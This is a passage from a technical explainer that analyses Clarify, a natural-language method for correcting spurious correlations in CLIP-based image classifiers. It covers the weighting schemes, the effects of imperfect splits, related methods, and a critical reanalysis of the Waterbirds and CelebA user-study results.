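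When a phrase with several conditions doesn't work, the right-hand side shows pictures that meet only one of them. For "dark backgrounds and tall trees", it might show birds over a dark sea and birds in a bright forest. An annotator can then enter each condition on its own and see which one separates the mistakes.

Single words can also mislead. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, broke CLIP's image lists down into thousands of recurring components. They looked for images outside a class that matched its name strongly, and flagged components that contributed far more than usual. After inspecting these by hand, they listed over 220 failures. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and some from compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat". Others came from writing inside the picture, where the letters cause the match. Larger versions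 of CLIP were better at separating images of a class from false matches. Longer prompts such as "an image of a crane" helped with writing in the picture, but less with double meanings.

Many of these ambiguities are harmless within one class. A folder of waterbirds, for example, contains few construction sites. They matter when both meanings can appear in the same class. If an annotator types "crane" for birds photographed at a harbour, the right-hand side may show long-legged birds along with gulls in front of loading machinery. The phrase can also match otherwise unrelated images that contain the word in a caption, logo or sign. Replacing "crane" with "harbour machinery" would fix the first problem, but the second may require removing or cropping the affected images.

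### Associations that CLIP brings with it

CLIP, which is supposed to detect the background, has itself learnt spurious associations from its captioned images, including between birds and their backgrounds. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, on Waterbirds. They classified each picture by comparing it with a text for each class, with no further training. Average accuracy was between 69.5% and 72.3%, but worst-group accuracy was only 44.5% to 50.3%.

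The same study found an association between gender and occupation. On generated pictures of workers, accuracy differed between men and women by 55 to 74 points, depending on the model, for the ten occupations with the largest gaps. The average gap across all the occupations tested was 13 to 16 points.

Backgrounds also affect how well CLIP recognizes ordinary objects. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 different settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by about 24 points on average. It hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Part of the fall may come from the editing, which can alter the object itself. On unedited ImageNet pictures, Agarwal and colleagues traced only 9.1% of CLIP's errors to the background, while 46.6% were confusions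 between similar categories, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang.

Whether CLIP's sensitivity to backgrounds harms Clarify depends on what the phrase describes. It does no harm with "forest", which names a background. But CLIP may match "seagulls" to any bird above the sea and miss gulls on land. The annotator would then think the classifier has trouble with gulls when the images are really split by background. A warning sign is that nearly all the matching images share a feature the phrase doesn't mention, such as a sea behind every "seagull" or a man in every picture that matches "doctor". A quick test is to look for gulls among the non-matching images on the left-hand side, where a correct split should leave hardly any.

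Some evidence suggests that text matching suffers less from such associations than the classifiers it is meant to correct. Dreyer and colleagues found that it resisted spurious cues better than a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image lists. But the advantage isn't general. On Waterbirds, with the ViT-L/14 size, Yeo and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 62.5% from a small trained classifier and 44.5% from text matching.

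### Medical and other specialised images

Switching to a model made for medicine may not make up for CLIP's limited coverage of medical images. Alhamoud and colleagues tested two such models, BioMedCLIP and CONCH, on chest X-rays. The models first chose between two conditions, then between statements that the X-ray does or does not show lung opacity. Accuracy was 15.8% lower on the second task for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% lower for CONCH. CONCH was developed for tissue slides, not X-rays, but it had the same disadvantage in the first task.

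A phrase may match an image correctly and still be too coarse. Dreyer and colleagues trained a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, on the image lists of a CLIP model made for skin pictures. The classifier learnt to treat a red tint in the image as a sign that a lesion was harmless, and adding red to the test images lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%. The researchers didn't test whether a phrase could find the affected images. Redness in the surrounding skin is a distraction, while redness in the lesion itself can be a symptom. Sorting images by a single number for their similarity to "red" may well put both in the same slice.

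This kind of error is the hardest to see on the page. A person without medical training can't tell whether the X-rays on the right show what the phrase describes, though they could easily spot a gull among the forest birds. A specialist could first check whether CLIP can match medical terms to images, by entering a term for something plainly visible in only some of the X-rays. If the page sorts those images badly, a low Error Score for a subtler term isn't evidence about the classifier.

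## Turning the two sets into weights and retraining

After a phrase divides a class into two slices, Clarify retrains the classifier to do well on both. In standard training, a slice with 5% of a class's images has 5% of that class's influence, so the classifier can do poorly on it with little effect on the average loss. Clarify raises the small slice's influence without adding images. Lee and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

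### Two weighting schemes

The slice-balanced scheme gives both slices the same total weight. If a class has N images and a slice has n of them, each image in that slice gets the weight

$$w=\frac{N}{2n}$$

The weights average 1 over the class, and images in the smaller slice get larger weights. The weights stay fixed throughout training.

The worst-slice scheme trains only on the slice that currently has the higher loss:

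$$\max\big(\mathcal{L}(f_\theta,D_{>}),\ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta,D_{\le})\big)$$

Here L is the classifier's average loss on a slice. The software trains on minibatches, which are small random draws of images, and adjusts the classifier slightly after each one. For each adjustment, it computes the average loss on each of the two slices within the minibatch and uses only the higher one. This is close to group DRO with slices in place of true groups, except that the group DRO of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a running weight for each group, while Clarify selects a slice anew for each minibatch.

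Both schemes can be written as weights on individual images. The table shows these weights for 100 images of one class, 5 of which match the phrase.

| Scheme | Each of the 5 matching images | Each of the 95 others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 | 1 |
| Slice-balanced | 10 | 0.53 |
| Worst-slice, when the matching images have the higher loss | 20 | 0 |
| Worst-slice, when the others have the higher loss | 0 | 1.05 |

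Suppose the average loss is 1.2 on the matching images and 0.1 on the others. Worst-slice training then trains only on the matching images until their loss falls below that of the others. After that, it alternates between the two sets, which keeps their losses close together. Slice-balanced training always gives the small slice of matching images half of the weight, whether the classifier is still failing on them or has already learned them well.

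The feedback is noisy because a minibatch contains few images from a small slice. If the slice has 5% of the images, about 19% of random minibatches of 32 contain none of them (0.95^32), which leaves nothing to compare. When a minibatch contains one matching image, that image alone determines which slice counts as worse. An engineer can avoid this by drawing a set number of images from each slice for every minibatch.

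Lee and colleagues report one set of results for Clarify without saying which scheme produced it, so we can't tell from their experiments which scheme is better.

### What the retraining changes

In all their experiments, the classifier is a single linear layer on top of CLIP. For each class, the layer multiplies CLIP's list of numbers for an image by that class's weights to get a score, and it predicts the class with the highest score. Retraining changes only this layer, so the software can compute each image's list once and reuse it.

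DFR also retrains only the last layer, so both methods depend on the features that layer receives. If CLIP's features describe the bird as well as the background, retraining can shift the emphasis from the background to the bird. But weighting the training images can't add information about what distinguishes two species if the features lack it. Lee and colleagues note that the same loss could train a whole network, but they didn't test that.

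### The other classes

The worst-slice formula covers only the two slices of one class. If it were used as written, a layer trained on waterbirds could reduce its loss to almost nothing by labeling every image a waterbird. The loss must therefore include the other classes somehow, but Lee and colleagues don't explain how.

There are at least two reasonable ways to set the weights. In Waterbirds, the software could give the two sets of waterbirds equal weight, keeping their total at 1,113, and leave each of the 3,682 landbirds at weight 1. Each waterbird set would then have about 12% of the total weight and the landbirds 77%. Or it could treat the landbirds as a third set and give each set a third, which would raise the waterbirds' share of the total weight from 23% to 67%.

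The choice could matter a great deal, judging by a comparison that Lee and colleagues ran without any phrases. They gave the classes equal total weight and otherwise trained in the standard way, using features from the smaller of their two CLIP models. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.1% to 65.8% on CelebA but fell from 63.4% to 48.6% on Waterbirds. Anyone who reimplements Clarify should record how the other classes enter the loss and compare the result with both a standard and a class-balanced classifier, because part of the gain may come from the class weights and not from the phrase.

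### When the split contains mistakes

CLIP rarely splits a class exactly as the annotator intended, and this affects the weights. In an invented example, a class has 1,000 images, 50 of which belong to the rare group.

With a perfect split, the slices have 50 and 950 images. The slice-balanced weights are 1,000 / (2 × 50) = 10 for each rare image and 1,000 / (2 × 950) ≈ 0.53 for each other image. The rare images then make up 50 × 10 = 500 of the total weight of 1,000, or 50%.

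Now suppose the phrase matches 40 of the 50 rare images and also, wrongly, 5% of the other 950, which is about 48 images.

1. The matching slice has 40 + 48 = 88 images, and the other slice has 912.
2. The weights are 1,000 / (2 × 88) = 5.68 and 1,000 / (2 × 912) = 0.55.
3. The 40 rare images in the matching slice carry 40 × 5.68 = 227.
4. The 10 that the phrase missed carry 10 × 0.55 = 5.5.
5. Together the rare group has about 233 of 1,000, or 23%.

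The rare group's share of the weight is less than half of what a perfect split gives, but more than four times its 5% share in standard training. The 48 wrongly matched images carry 27% of the weight, more than the whole rare group. The weight of each of the 10 missed images drops from 1 to 0.55.

The rare group's share is always the average of the rare fraction of the matching slice (here 40/88) and the rare fraction of the other slice (here 10/912). Wrong matches therefore do more harm than misses, as other invented splits of the same class show.

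| Split | Weight of a matching image | Share of weight on the rare group | Equivalent number of equally weighted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | none | 5% | 1,000 |
| Perfect | 10 | 50% | 190 |
| 40 of 50 rare images, 48 wrong matches | 5.68 | 23% | 321 |
| All 50 rare images, 143 wrong matches | 2.59 | 13% | 623 |
| 20 of 50 rare images, no wrong matches | 25 | 52% | 78 |

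When the rare group is this small, it makes sense to set a fairly strict similarity threshold. A phrase that misses ten rare images and matches 5% of the others is more useful than one that finds every rare image but matches 15% of the others. The Error Score doesn't favor the stricter phrase, because it gives the misclassified images as a group the same importance as the correctly classified ones, however few they are. If the classifier's mistakes were exactly the rare images, the looser phrase would score 0.85 and the stricter one 0.75.

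The faulty split affects the worst-slice scheme differently. When the matching slice has the higher loss, all of the weight is on its 88 images. The rare group makes up 40 of them, so it gets 45% of the weight. When training switches to the other slice, its share falls to about 1%.

If a phrase has nothing to do with the rare group, each slice contains about 5% rare images, so reweighting leaves their share at 5% and barely helps the group. The phrase still harms training, because a small slice of arbitrary images then dominates it.

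### Very small slices

The last column of the table uses a standard rule from survey statistics. Unequal weights make a result only as reliable as one from a smaller number of equally weighted images. For two slices weighted to count equally, that number is 4 × n₁ × n₂ / N. With 1,000 images, it is 190 for a perfect split and 78 for a slice of 20 images.

With so few images carrying half of the weight, the new layer may learn whatever those images share. If 12 of the 20 show the same species of duck, the layer can fit that species and do no better on other waterbirds in forests. Wrong class labels also do more harm, since five mislabelled images among the 50 in the perfect split carry 5% of the weight instead of 0.5%. The worst-slice scheme may focus on them, because a wrongly labelled image usually keeps a high loss. This could matter for Clarify's phrases about shades of blond in CelebA,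 where the labels are doubtful.

A linear layer can memorise less than a full network, which gives some protection against overfitting. Sagawa and colleagues needed a strong penalty on large weights, or early stopping, for group DRO to help on images the network hadn't seen. Lee and colleagues add no such setting, and they count it as an advantage that their method needs no tuning beyond ordinary training. This is convenient for large classes, but for a slice of a few dozen images, an engineer would do well to cap the weights and check the result on matching images not used in annotation or training.

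### What happens to average accuracy

Wang and Lu used group DRO on Waterbirds to measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when it stops relying on a shortcut. Accuracy on pictures whose background matches the class fell from 98.1% to 95.8%, and average accuracy fell from 96.8% to 95.0%.

Lee and colleagues compared average accuracy after standard training, retraining with their own phrase, and the two methods that use true group labels.

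| Data and CLIP model | Standard training | Clarify | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 96.0% | 83.8% | 90.8% | 88.1% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 97.4% | 96.8% | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 95.4% | 92.1% | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 94.6% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 91.1% |

On CelebA, all three corrections lowered average accuracy by between 3.3 and 3.7 points, so the loss seems to come from giving up gender as a cue, no matter who supplies the groups. On Waterbirds with the smaller CLIP model, ResNet-50, the phrase lowered average accuracy by 12.2 points, compared with 5.2 or 7.9 for true group labels. The imperfect split and the unknown weight on landbirds could each explain the difference. With the larger model, the phrase lowered average accuracy by only 0.6 points, but it also raised worst-group accuracy only slightly, from 79.5% to 81.8%.

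Whether the drop in average accuracy is acceptable depends on where people will use the classifier. If 95% of the waterbirds in their images are on water, users will notice the drop. If they use it in a new region with more forest, the old average no longer describes its performance. The two slices also don't need equal weight. Giving each rare image in the perfect split a weight of 5 instead of 10 would put 25% of the weight on the rare group and should reduce accuracy on the rest by less, though Lee and colleagues didn't try intermediate weights.

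### Several phrases for one class

Clarify retrains with only the highest-scoring phrase for each class, so if a class has two separate faults, the second stays uncorrected.

Using both phrases would make four slices, some of them very small. Suppose "forest" matches 5% of the 1,000 images and "dim light" matches 10%, independently of each other. Only 5 images match both. If all four slices had equal total weight, each of those 5 images would have a weight of 1,000 / (4 × 5) = 50. Three phrases would make eight slices, and the smallest might be empty. Balancing each phrase separately, but not their combinations, would lead to less extreme weights, but a classifier may do worst on those combinations.

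When several classes have phrases, the software could look for the worse slice within each class or for the single worst slice across all classes. The second option would put all the weight on one class at a time.

### When correcting one shortcut strengthens another

Reweighting balances only the feature that the phrase describes, and it can create a new shortcut. In the invented class of 1,000 waterbirds, suppose that 30 of the 50 forest pictures are in dim light, along with 95 of the other 950. Dim pictures then make up 12.5% of the class. If 12.5% of the landbird pictures are also dim, lighting doesn't help predict the class, so standard training doesn't push the classifier to use it.

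After a perfect split on "forest", the 30 dim forest pictures of waterbirds have a weight of 10 each, and the 95 other dim waterbird pictures have a weight of 0.53 each. Together they carry 350 of the waterbirds' total weight of 1,000, or 35%. In the training loss, dim light is now almost three times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds. The retrained classifier may learn that dim light suggests a waterbird and so misclassify landbirds in dim light, which the annotator never looked at.

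The same problem can arise more simply, without an accident in the weights. If two features both correlate with the class and the annotator describes only one, the classifier can rely more on the other.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues gave this problem its usual name in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), after the arcade game in which hitting one mole brings up another. They found that when images contain several shortcuts, reducing a model's reliance on one increases its reliance on others. Their dataset, UrbanCars, contains car pictures with two independent shortcuts, the scene behind the car and an object that appears with it. They also proposed Last Layer Ensemble, which combines several last layers to deal with several shortcuts at once.

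Newer results show how much harder it is to correct two shortcuts, as in UrbanCars, than one, as in Waterbirds. Wang and Lu tested the usual remedies, averaging over two kinds of network. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds but 68.9% on UrbanCars, and DFR reached 89.8% and 66.2%. On UrbanCars, standard training reached 47.7%, Last Layer Ensemble 72.1%, and Wang and Lu's own method 77.3%. Their method replaces the network's internal values where the misleading cue appears, so it needs a mask that marks the cue in each picture, which a typed phrase doesn't provide.

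*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) separates the two shortcuts. The table shows how many points accuracy falls below its level on pictures distributed like the training set when the background, the object or both point to the wrong class. None of the methods shown uses group labels.

| Method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0% |
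| SPARE | −7.3 | −6.1 | −45.4 | 32.3% |
| Sebra | −3.8 | −14.8 | −23.2 | 60.3% |
| ShortcutProbe | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 | 88.5% |
| Peel, with a hand-made list | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | 94.1% |

After standard training, each misleading cue lowers accuracy by about 10 points or less on its own, but the two together lower it by 61. A correct cue makes up for a misleading one, so someone who tested only the background would think the classifier was nearly sound.

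Sebra, an earlier method, shows the Whac-A-Mole pattern. It roughly halved the gap for the background, while the gap for the object grew from 10.1 to 14.8 points. The object gap varied by 8 points between runs, though, so the increase may be due to chance. ShortcutProbe nearly closed all three gaps but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 98.5% to 94.3%. Peel, the paper's own method, closed them and lowered that accuracy by 1.2 points. Peel's result comes from its own designers, and this version starts from a hand-made list, apparently of the cues to remove. If so, it has the same weakness as a phrase, since someone has to think of the cue.

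The obvious defence for Clarify is a second round in which an annotator reviews the retrained classifier's mistakes. The new weights would have to preserve the first correction, or the first shortcut could return. Lee and colleagues retrained once per annotation, so they didn't test whether repeated rounds converge.

### Gathering new images instead

Lee and colleagues also proposed using a phrase to gather new training images that fit it, but they report no result for this.

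Reweighting takes almost no extra work, but it can't add information about the rare group, however high the weights. Adding 200 new pictures of waterbirds in forests to the invented class would raise the rare group from 50 images in 1,000 to 250 in 1,200, or 21% of the class. That is about the share that the faulty split produced, but with 250 different pictures instead of 50. However, each new picture needs a correct class label, and new pictures may differ from the old ones in ways that create another shortcut.

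In AdaVision, a 2023 system by Gao and colleagues, someone describes a possible weakness in the classifier, and the system uses CLIP to retrieve matching pictures from LAION-5B, a vast collection of captioned web images. It then runs the classifier on these pictures and trains it further on the ones it gets wrong. Xu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *SafeFix* (2025) that such training can lower accuracy on pictures the classifier used to handle well.

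SafeFix generates the new pictures. It uses language models and image models to find the weak slices instead of relying on a typed description, but its four-step repair would work just as well with one.

1. The software looks for a feature that is rare in the data and on which the classifier does worse than average, such as red hair in a classifier that detects lipstick.
2. An image generator edits real training pictures to add the feature while keeping the outlines and the class label.
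3. A vision-language model checks that each edited picture has the new feature and still fits its label. Between 70% and 80% pass.
4. The software adds those pictures to the training set and trains the classifier again.

Generating 1,000 pictures took about an hour, and checking them took ten minutes. Xu and colleagues tested the method on lipstick detection in CelebA, where adding 1,000 pictures to 80,000 raised the accuracy of a small network, ResNet-18, from 90.68% to 91.69%. On ten ImageNet classes, adding 100 pictures of pink or fabric objects raised accuracy from 71.81% to 74.08%. Accuracy on objects with a fabric texture rose from 65.85% to 75.61%. Accuracy on pictures with rocks in the background, which the new images did not target, stayed the same.

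These gains are probably somewhat too high, because Xu and colleagues measured them on the same validation images they had used to find the weak slices. The slices are also small. They define a rare feature as one that appears in under 5% of the validation images, here fewer than 130, so the ten-point gain on fabric amounts to at most a dozen images.

In one of their tests, yellow hair and red hair were both rare, but a classifier built on CLIP was weak only on people with yellow hair. Adding pictures with yellow hair raised accuracy on that group by 5.14 points, while adding pictures with red hair lowered accuracy on people with red hair by 0.81 points. New data for a group that doesn't need help can therefore do slight harm, which is a reason to check a phrase against the classifier's mistakes before collecting pictures.

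Xu and colleagues also compared repairing one weakness with repairing several at once. They counted how many rare features still had below-average accuracy after training ResNet-18 on the new pictures.

| Data | Features added to the new pictures | Weak features left |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | None | 10 |
| CelebA | Sad expression | 7 |
| CelebA | Red hair, brown skin and sad expression | 4 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | None | 13 |
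| ImageNet, ten classes | Fabric texture | 10 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Pink colour | 9 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Pink colour and fabric texture | 7 |

No single repair increased the number of weak features, so these counts don't show the Whac-A-Mole effect. But the counts are a blunt measure. Xu and colleagues note that they depend on the cut-offs for "rare" and "below average", and a feature that was already weak could get worse without changing the count. Average accuracy would have been a poor guide to which features to repair. With 10,000 new CelebA pictures, repairing the sad expression alone gave 91.76% and repairing all three features gave 91.71%, although the single repair left more of the weak features in place.

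## Time spent and accuracy gained in the user study

Lee and colleagues retrained the Waterbirds and CelebA classifiers with the phrases that the 26 Prolific participants had typed, then measured accuracy on each group to see whether the classifiers had improved.

Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset (standard deviation 2.5 minutes). Because times can't be negative, a spread this wide suggests that most people finished faster than the average and a few took much longer. Judging by the published list of phrases, each person tried about three or four phrases on Waterbirds, which leaves less than a minute for each.

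### Accuracy with the smaller CLIP model

The participants' results are for a classifier built on ResNet-50, the smaller of the two CLIP models. The table compares these results with those of methods that need less or more information than Clarify.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class prompts (no training) | 36.6% | 92.2% | 74.0% | 81.9% |
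| Group prompts (no training) | 55.9% | 87.8% | 70.8% | 82.6% |
| Standard training | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Class-balanced training | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Clarify, an author's phrase | 75.7% | 83.8% | 89.1% | 92.1% |
| DFR (group labels) | 78.7% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
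| Group DRO (group labels) | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

Class prompts are plain text matching with CLIP. Group prompts also name the spurious attribute, as in "a waterbird on land". The figures for both come from a 2022 paper by Michael Zhang and Christopher Ré, and Lee and colleagues produced the figures in the other rows from their own runs.

On Waterbirds, the average participant's phrase raised worst-group accuracy from 63.4% to 69.8% and lowered average accuracy from 96.0% to 84.1%. The average must be weighted by the mix of groups in the training set, as in the work of Sagawa and colleagues, because the errors in the worst group alone would pull an unweighted test average below 96.0%. Out of 1,000 pictures with that mix, the classifier would now get 159 wrong instead of 40. Only about 12 of the 1,000 would be waterbirds on land, so if they are the worst group, the 6.4-point gain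 amounts to less than one extra correct picture. Using the phrase makes sense only for someone who expects a far larger share of birds on the "wrong" background than the training set contains.

The tradeoff was much better on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose from 31.1% to 83.7% and average accuracy fell by only 2.2 points. If blond men are the worst group, the classifier went from recognising 56 of the 180 in the test set to about 151.

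However, much of that gain is available without any phrase. Only 15% of the CelebA training images show blond people, so standard training biases the classifier towards "not blond". Giving the two classes equal weight raises worst-group accuracy to 65.8%. The average participant's phrase adds another 17.9 points and lowers average accuracy by 0.2 points. This is the study's strongest evidence that a phrase adds something, since the comparison removes the effect of class size and average accuracy hardly changes.

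Methods that use true group labels still did better than the average participant. DFR was ahead by 8.9 points on Waterbirds and 6.9 on CelebA, and group DRO by 11.5 and 5.5. The best participant on Waterbirds beat both methods, but that was the highest result among 26 people, who typed roughly 100 phrases in total.

### What the headline gain is measured against

Lee and colleagues report that the participants' phrases raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 17.1%. The earlier workshop abstract, *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language*, gives 7.3%. Neither figure comes with a baseline, and it isn't clear whether "%" means percentage points. The ImageNet results are the same in both versions. The published paper's abstract omits the user-study figure, but its introduction still includes it.

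The gain of the average participant can be worked out for each candidate baseline on ResNet-50.

| Baseline | Gain on Waterbirds | Gain on CelebA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class prompts | 33.2 | 9.7 | 21.5 |
| Group prompts | 13.9 | 12.9 | 13.4 |
| Standard training | 6.4 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Class-balanced training | 21.2 | 17.9 | 19.6 |
| Worst-class training | 13.9 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
| Strongest of these on each dataset | 6.4 | 9.7 | 8.1 |

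Worst-class training is a variant that trains only on whichever class currently has the higher loss. It is unclear where the 17.1 comes from, since no row gives that figure. Pairing class-balanced training on Waterbirds with group prompts on CelebA gives 17.05, but there is no reason to pair them. The best participant beats the strongest baselines by an average of 17.0 points, which is close, but Lee and colleagues describe the 17.1 as an average over participants.

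The workshop's 7.3 is closest to the last row, the comparison with the strongest baseline on each dataset. The match isn't exact, and the workshop results may have come from earlier runs.

The last row is the most useful to an engineer deciding whether to use phrases, because the alternatives in it take no extra effort. However, finding out that class balancing hurts on Waterbirds and helps on CelebA requires measuring worst-group accuracy, which takes group labels. If one baseline is used for both datasets, class-balanced training is a reasonable choice, and the average gain is then about 20 points.

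The accuracy reported for standard training on the same CLIP model varies widely. Zhang and Ré report 7.9% on Waterbirds and 11.9% on CelebA, while Lee and colleagues got 63.4% and 31.1% in their own runs. Measured from Zhang and Ré's figures, the average participant would have gained 67 points. On Waterbirds, the two standard training results differ by 55.5 points, almost nine times the gain from the average participant's phrase, so a gain means little unless the same people ran both sides of the comparison.

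### How the researchers chose each participant's phrase

The row for the average participant shows a favourable case. Most people entered several phrases for each dataset, and Lee and colleagues took each person's phrase with the best worst-group accuracy after retraining, then averaged those 26 results.

If a participant types three phrases that lead to worst-group accuracies of 55%, 62% and 70%, the study counts the 70%. The researchers could pick that phrase because Waterbirds and CelebA come with group labels. A hospital or shop that used Clarify because it had no group labels could not tell which of the three phrases to use.

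Clarify's own rule, which needs no group labels, is to choose the phrase with the highest Error Score. Lee and colleagues list the phrase each participant would have got under this rule, but they don't report the accuracy of classifiers retrained on those phrases. They presumably had these numbers, since they had already retrained on the participants' phrases.

On Waterbirds, the published lists of best-performing phrases and top-scoring phrases have at most 17 or 18 entries in common, so the two rules picked different phrases for at least eight of the 26 participants. On CelebA, the lists have six entries in common: "men" twice, "females", "bleach blonds", "pink", and one long phrase about hair that isn't blond. For at least 20 participants on CelebA, the classifier in the results table is therefore not the one Clarify would have produced.

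It is unknown how much worse the Error Score's choices did. The difference could be small on CelebA, where the participants' results were close together, averaging 83.6% with a standard deviation of 3.1 points and a maximum of 88.9%. With that spread, none of the 26 results can be more than about 15 points below the average, so even the least successful participant's best phrase reached at least 68%, which is higher than class-balanced training achieved.

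This consistency is odd, because the best-performing phrases on CelebA include "glasses", "smiles", "curls" and "backgrounds", none of which obviously describes blond men. Some may be indirect signs of gender, or CLIP may have matched them to something else. The retraining procedure may also help on CelebA whatever the phrase, for instance by changing how much weight the blond class gets. Retraining with a phrase unrelated to the pictures, such as "bicycle", would show how much of the gain remains, but the published tables include no such control.

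On Waterbirds, the wording seems to matter more. The average was 69.8%, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points. If the results follow a bell curve, even the best phrase from about a quarter of the participants did worse than standard training.

### The significance test

Lee and colleagues used an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether the averages of several sets of results differ by more than chance would explain. They report F(1, 24) = 12.96 for Waterbirds and F(1, 24) = 262.44 for CelebA, both highly significant. The numbers in brackets are the degrees of freedom. In an ordinary single-factor ANOVA, the first is the number of sets minus one and the second is the number of results minus the number of sets.

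That means two sets with 26 results in total. But the 26 participants already account for all of them, which leaves none for the baseline. Either the test left out some participants or it had a different form.

One form fits the figures fairly well. Comparing 25 participants with a single fixed number also gives 1 and 24 degrees of freedom, and the expected F follows from the published averages and standard deviations:

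$$F=\left(\frac{\text{average}-\text{baseline}}{\text{SD}/\sqrt{25}}\right)^2$$

Using 63.4 as the Waterbirds baseline gives F = (6.4 / 1.8)² ≈ 12.6, close to the reported 12.96. Using 74.0 as the CelebA baseline gives F = (9.6 / 0.62)² ≈ 240, compared with the reported 262.44. Rounding in the inputs could explain part of the difference. No other baseline in the table gives an F close to the reported value on either dataset. If this reconstruction is right, the tested gains over the strongest baselines are 6.4 and 9.6 points, compared with the advertised 17.1.

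A follow-up test compared all pairs of methods. In the preprint, every difference was significant except the one between class prompts and group prompts on Waterbirds. In the published paper, Lee and colleagues claim significance only for the differences between Clarify and the baselines, on both datasets.

All of these tests use each participant's best phrase as judged by group labels, so they don't show that the phrase Clarify itself chooses would beat the baselines. They also account only for chance variation between people. A significant result therefore means that 26 other people from the same pool would probably do about as well on these two datasets, but it isn't evidence of how phrases would do on a third.

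### The larger CLIP model

For ViT-L/14, the larger CLIP model, Lee and colleagues report results only for a phrase written by an author, so there is no evidence on how well non-experts would do with this model. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.5% | 25.7% |
| Class-balanced training | 71.1% | 63.7% |
| RoboShot | 45.2% | 82.6% |
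| Contrastive Adapter | 86.9% | 84.6% |
| Clarify, an author's phrase | 81.8% | 88.8% |
| DFR (group labels) | 85.9% | 89.0% |
| Group DRO (group labels) | 88.5% | 88.1% |

On Waterbirds, the larger model does better from the start, probably because its features describe the birds in more detail and the last layer relies less on the background. Group DRO then adds 9.0 points, so there was still much to correct, but the phrase adds only 2.3. On CelebA, the phrase does as well as group labels. The bottom three methods in the table are within a point of each other, a difference of fewer than two of the 180 blond men in the test set.

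The Contrastive Adapter, from Zhang and Ré's 2022 paper, is the least favorable comparison for Clarify. It trains a small network on top of CLIP's features. Lee and colleagues list it among the methods that use class labels but no group labels, and it needs no phrase either. On Waterbirds, it beats the author's phrase by 5.1 points with the larger model and reaches 83.7% with ResNet-50, higher than any participant. On CelebA, Clarify is 4.2 points ahead with the larger model but falls short of the adapter's 90.0% with ResNet-50.

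These figures appear only in an appendix table, and the main results table omits the adapter. Kirichenko and colleagues pointed out that methods of this type often use a validation set with group labels to choose their settings, so the adapter may depend on group labels more than it appears to. But the participants' phrases were also selected using group labels. On the paper's evidence, someone with only class labels has at least one alternative that does about as well without an annotator.

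RoboShot (Adila and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to automatically rewrite the texts that CLIP compares with the pictures, without training on labelled images. Lee and colleagues report that Clarify, given the author's phrase, scored 81.8% against RoboShot's 45.2% on Waterbirds and 88.8% against 82.6% on CelebA. They call the comparison unfair in both directions, because RoboShot uses a powerful language model and Clarify uses a person's feedback.

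A bigger imbalance is that Clarify also has thousands of class labels. On Waterbirds, standard training with those labels and no phrase reaches 79.5%, which accounts for 34.3 points of Clarify's 36.6-point lead over RoboShot. The phrase adds the other 2.3. On CelebA, RoboShot is far ahead of both standard and class-balanced training, so the comparison there is better evidence of the phrase's effect. Clarify leads by 6.2 points, or about 11 more blond men classified correctly.

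Results for methods without training also depend heavily on the texts used. For ViT-L/14 with class prompts, Zhang and Ré report a worst-group accuracy of 62.1% on CelebA, while Adila and colleagues report 74.3%. With group prompts on Waterbirds, they report 27.4% and 10.4%, respectively. RoboShot did better on Waterbirds with another model, AltCLIP, reaching 54.8%.

### Hair colours that nobody had labelled

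The errors that participants noticed on "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" people are harder to measure than those on blond men. Lee and colleagues call these shade-related errors new model failures in the preprint and previously unknown spurious correlations in the published paper. The preprint's weaker description fits better, since hair shade, unlike gender, is relevant to the class label.

The finding rests on what the participants noticed and on example pictures of lighter and darker hair. Lee and colleagues don't give the classifier's accuracy on either shade, before or after retraining, so the size of the problem is unknown. CelebA has no labels for shades of blond, so someone would have to label a sample of the test images by shade to measure the problem.

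Worst-group accuracy can't show an improvement here either, because CelebA's four groups don't distinguish shades of hair color. If a phrase made the classifier better on dark-blond women, who belong to a large group with fairly high accuracy, worst-group accuracy might not change.

The published phrases are consistent with this. Four participants got their highest Error Score from a phrase about darker blond hair, such as "darker blonde" or "darker than blond", so that shade predicted the classifier's mistakes better than anything else they tried. None of the four got their best worst-group accuracy from that phrase. The phrases may have corrected nothing, or they may have corrected errors on dark-blond people, whom the four groups used to measure accuracy don't separate out. Selecting phrases by worst-group accuracy, as the study did, favours descriptions of the weakness researchers had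 already found over descriptions of new ones.

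## Repeating the procedure across ImageNet

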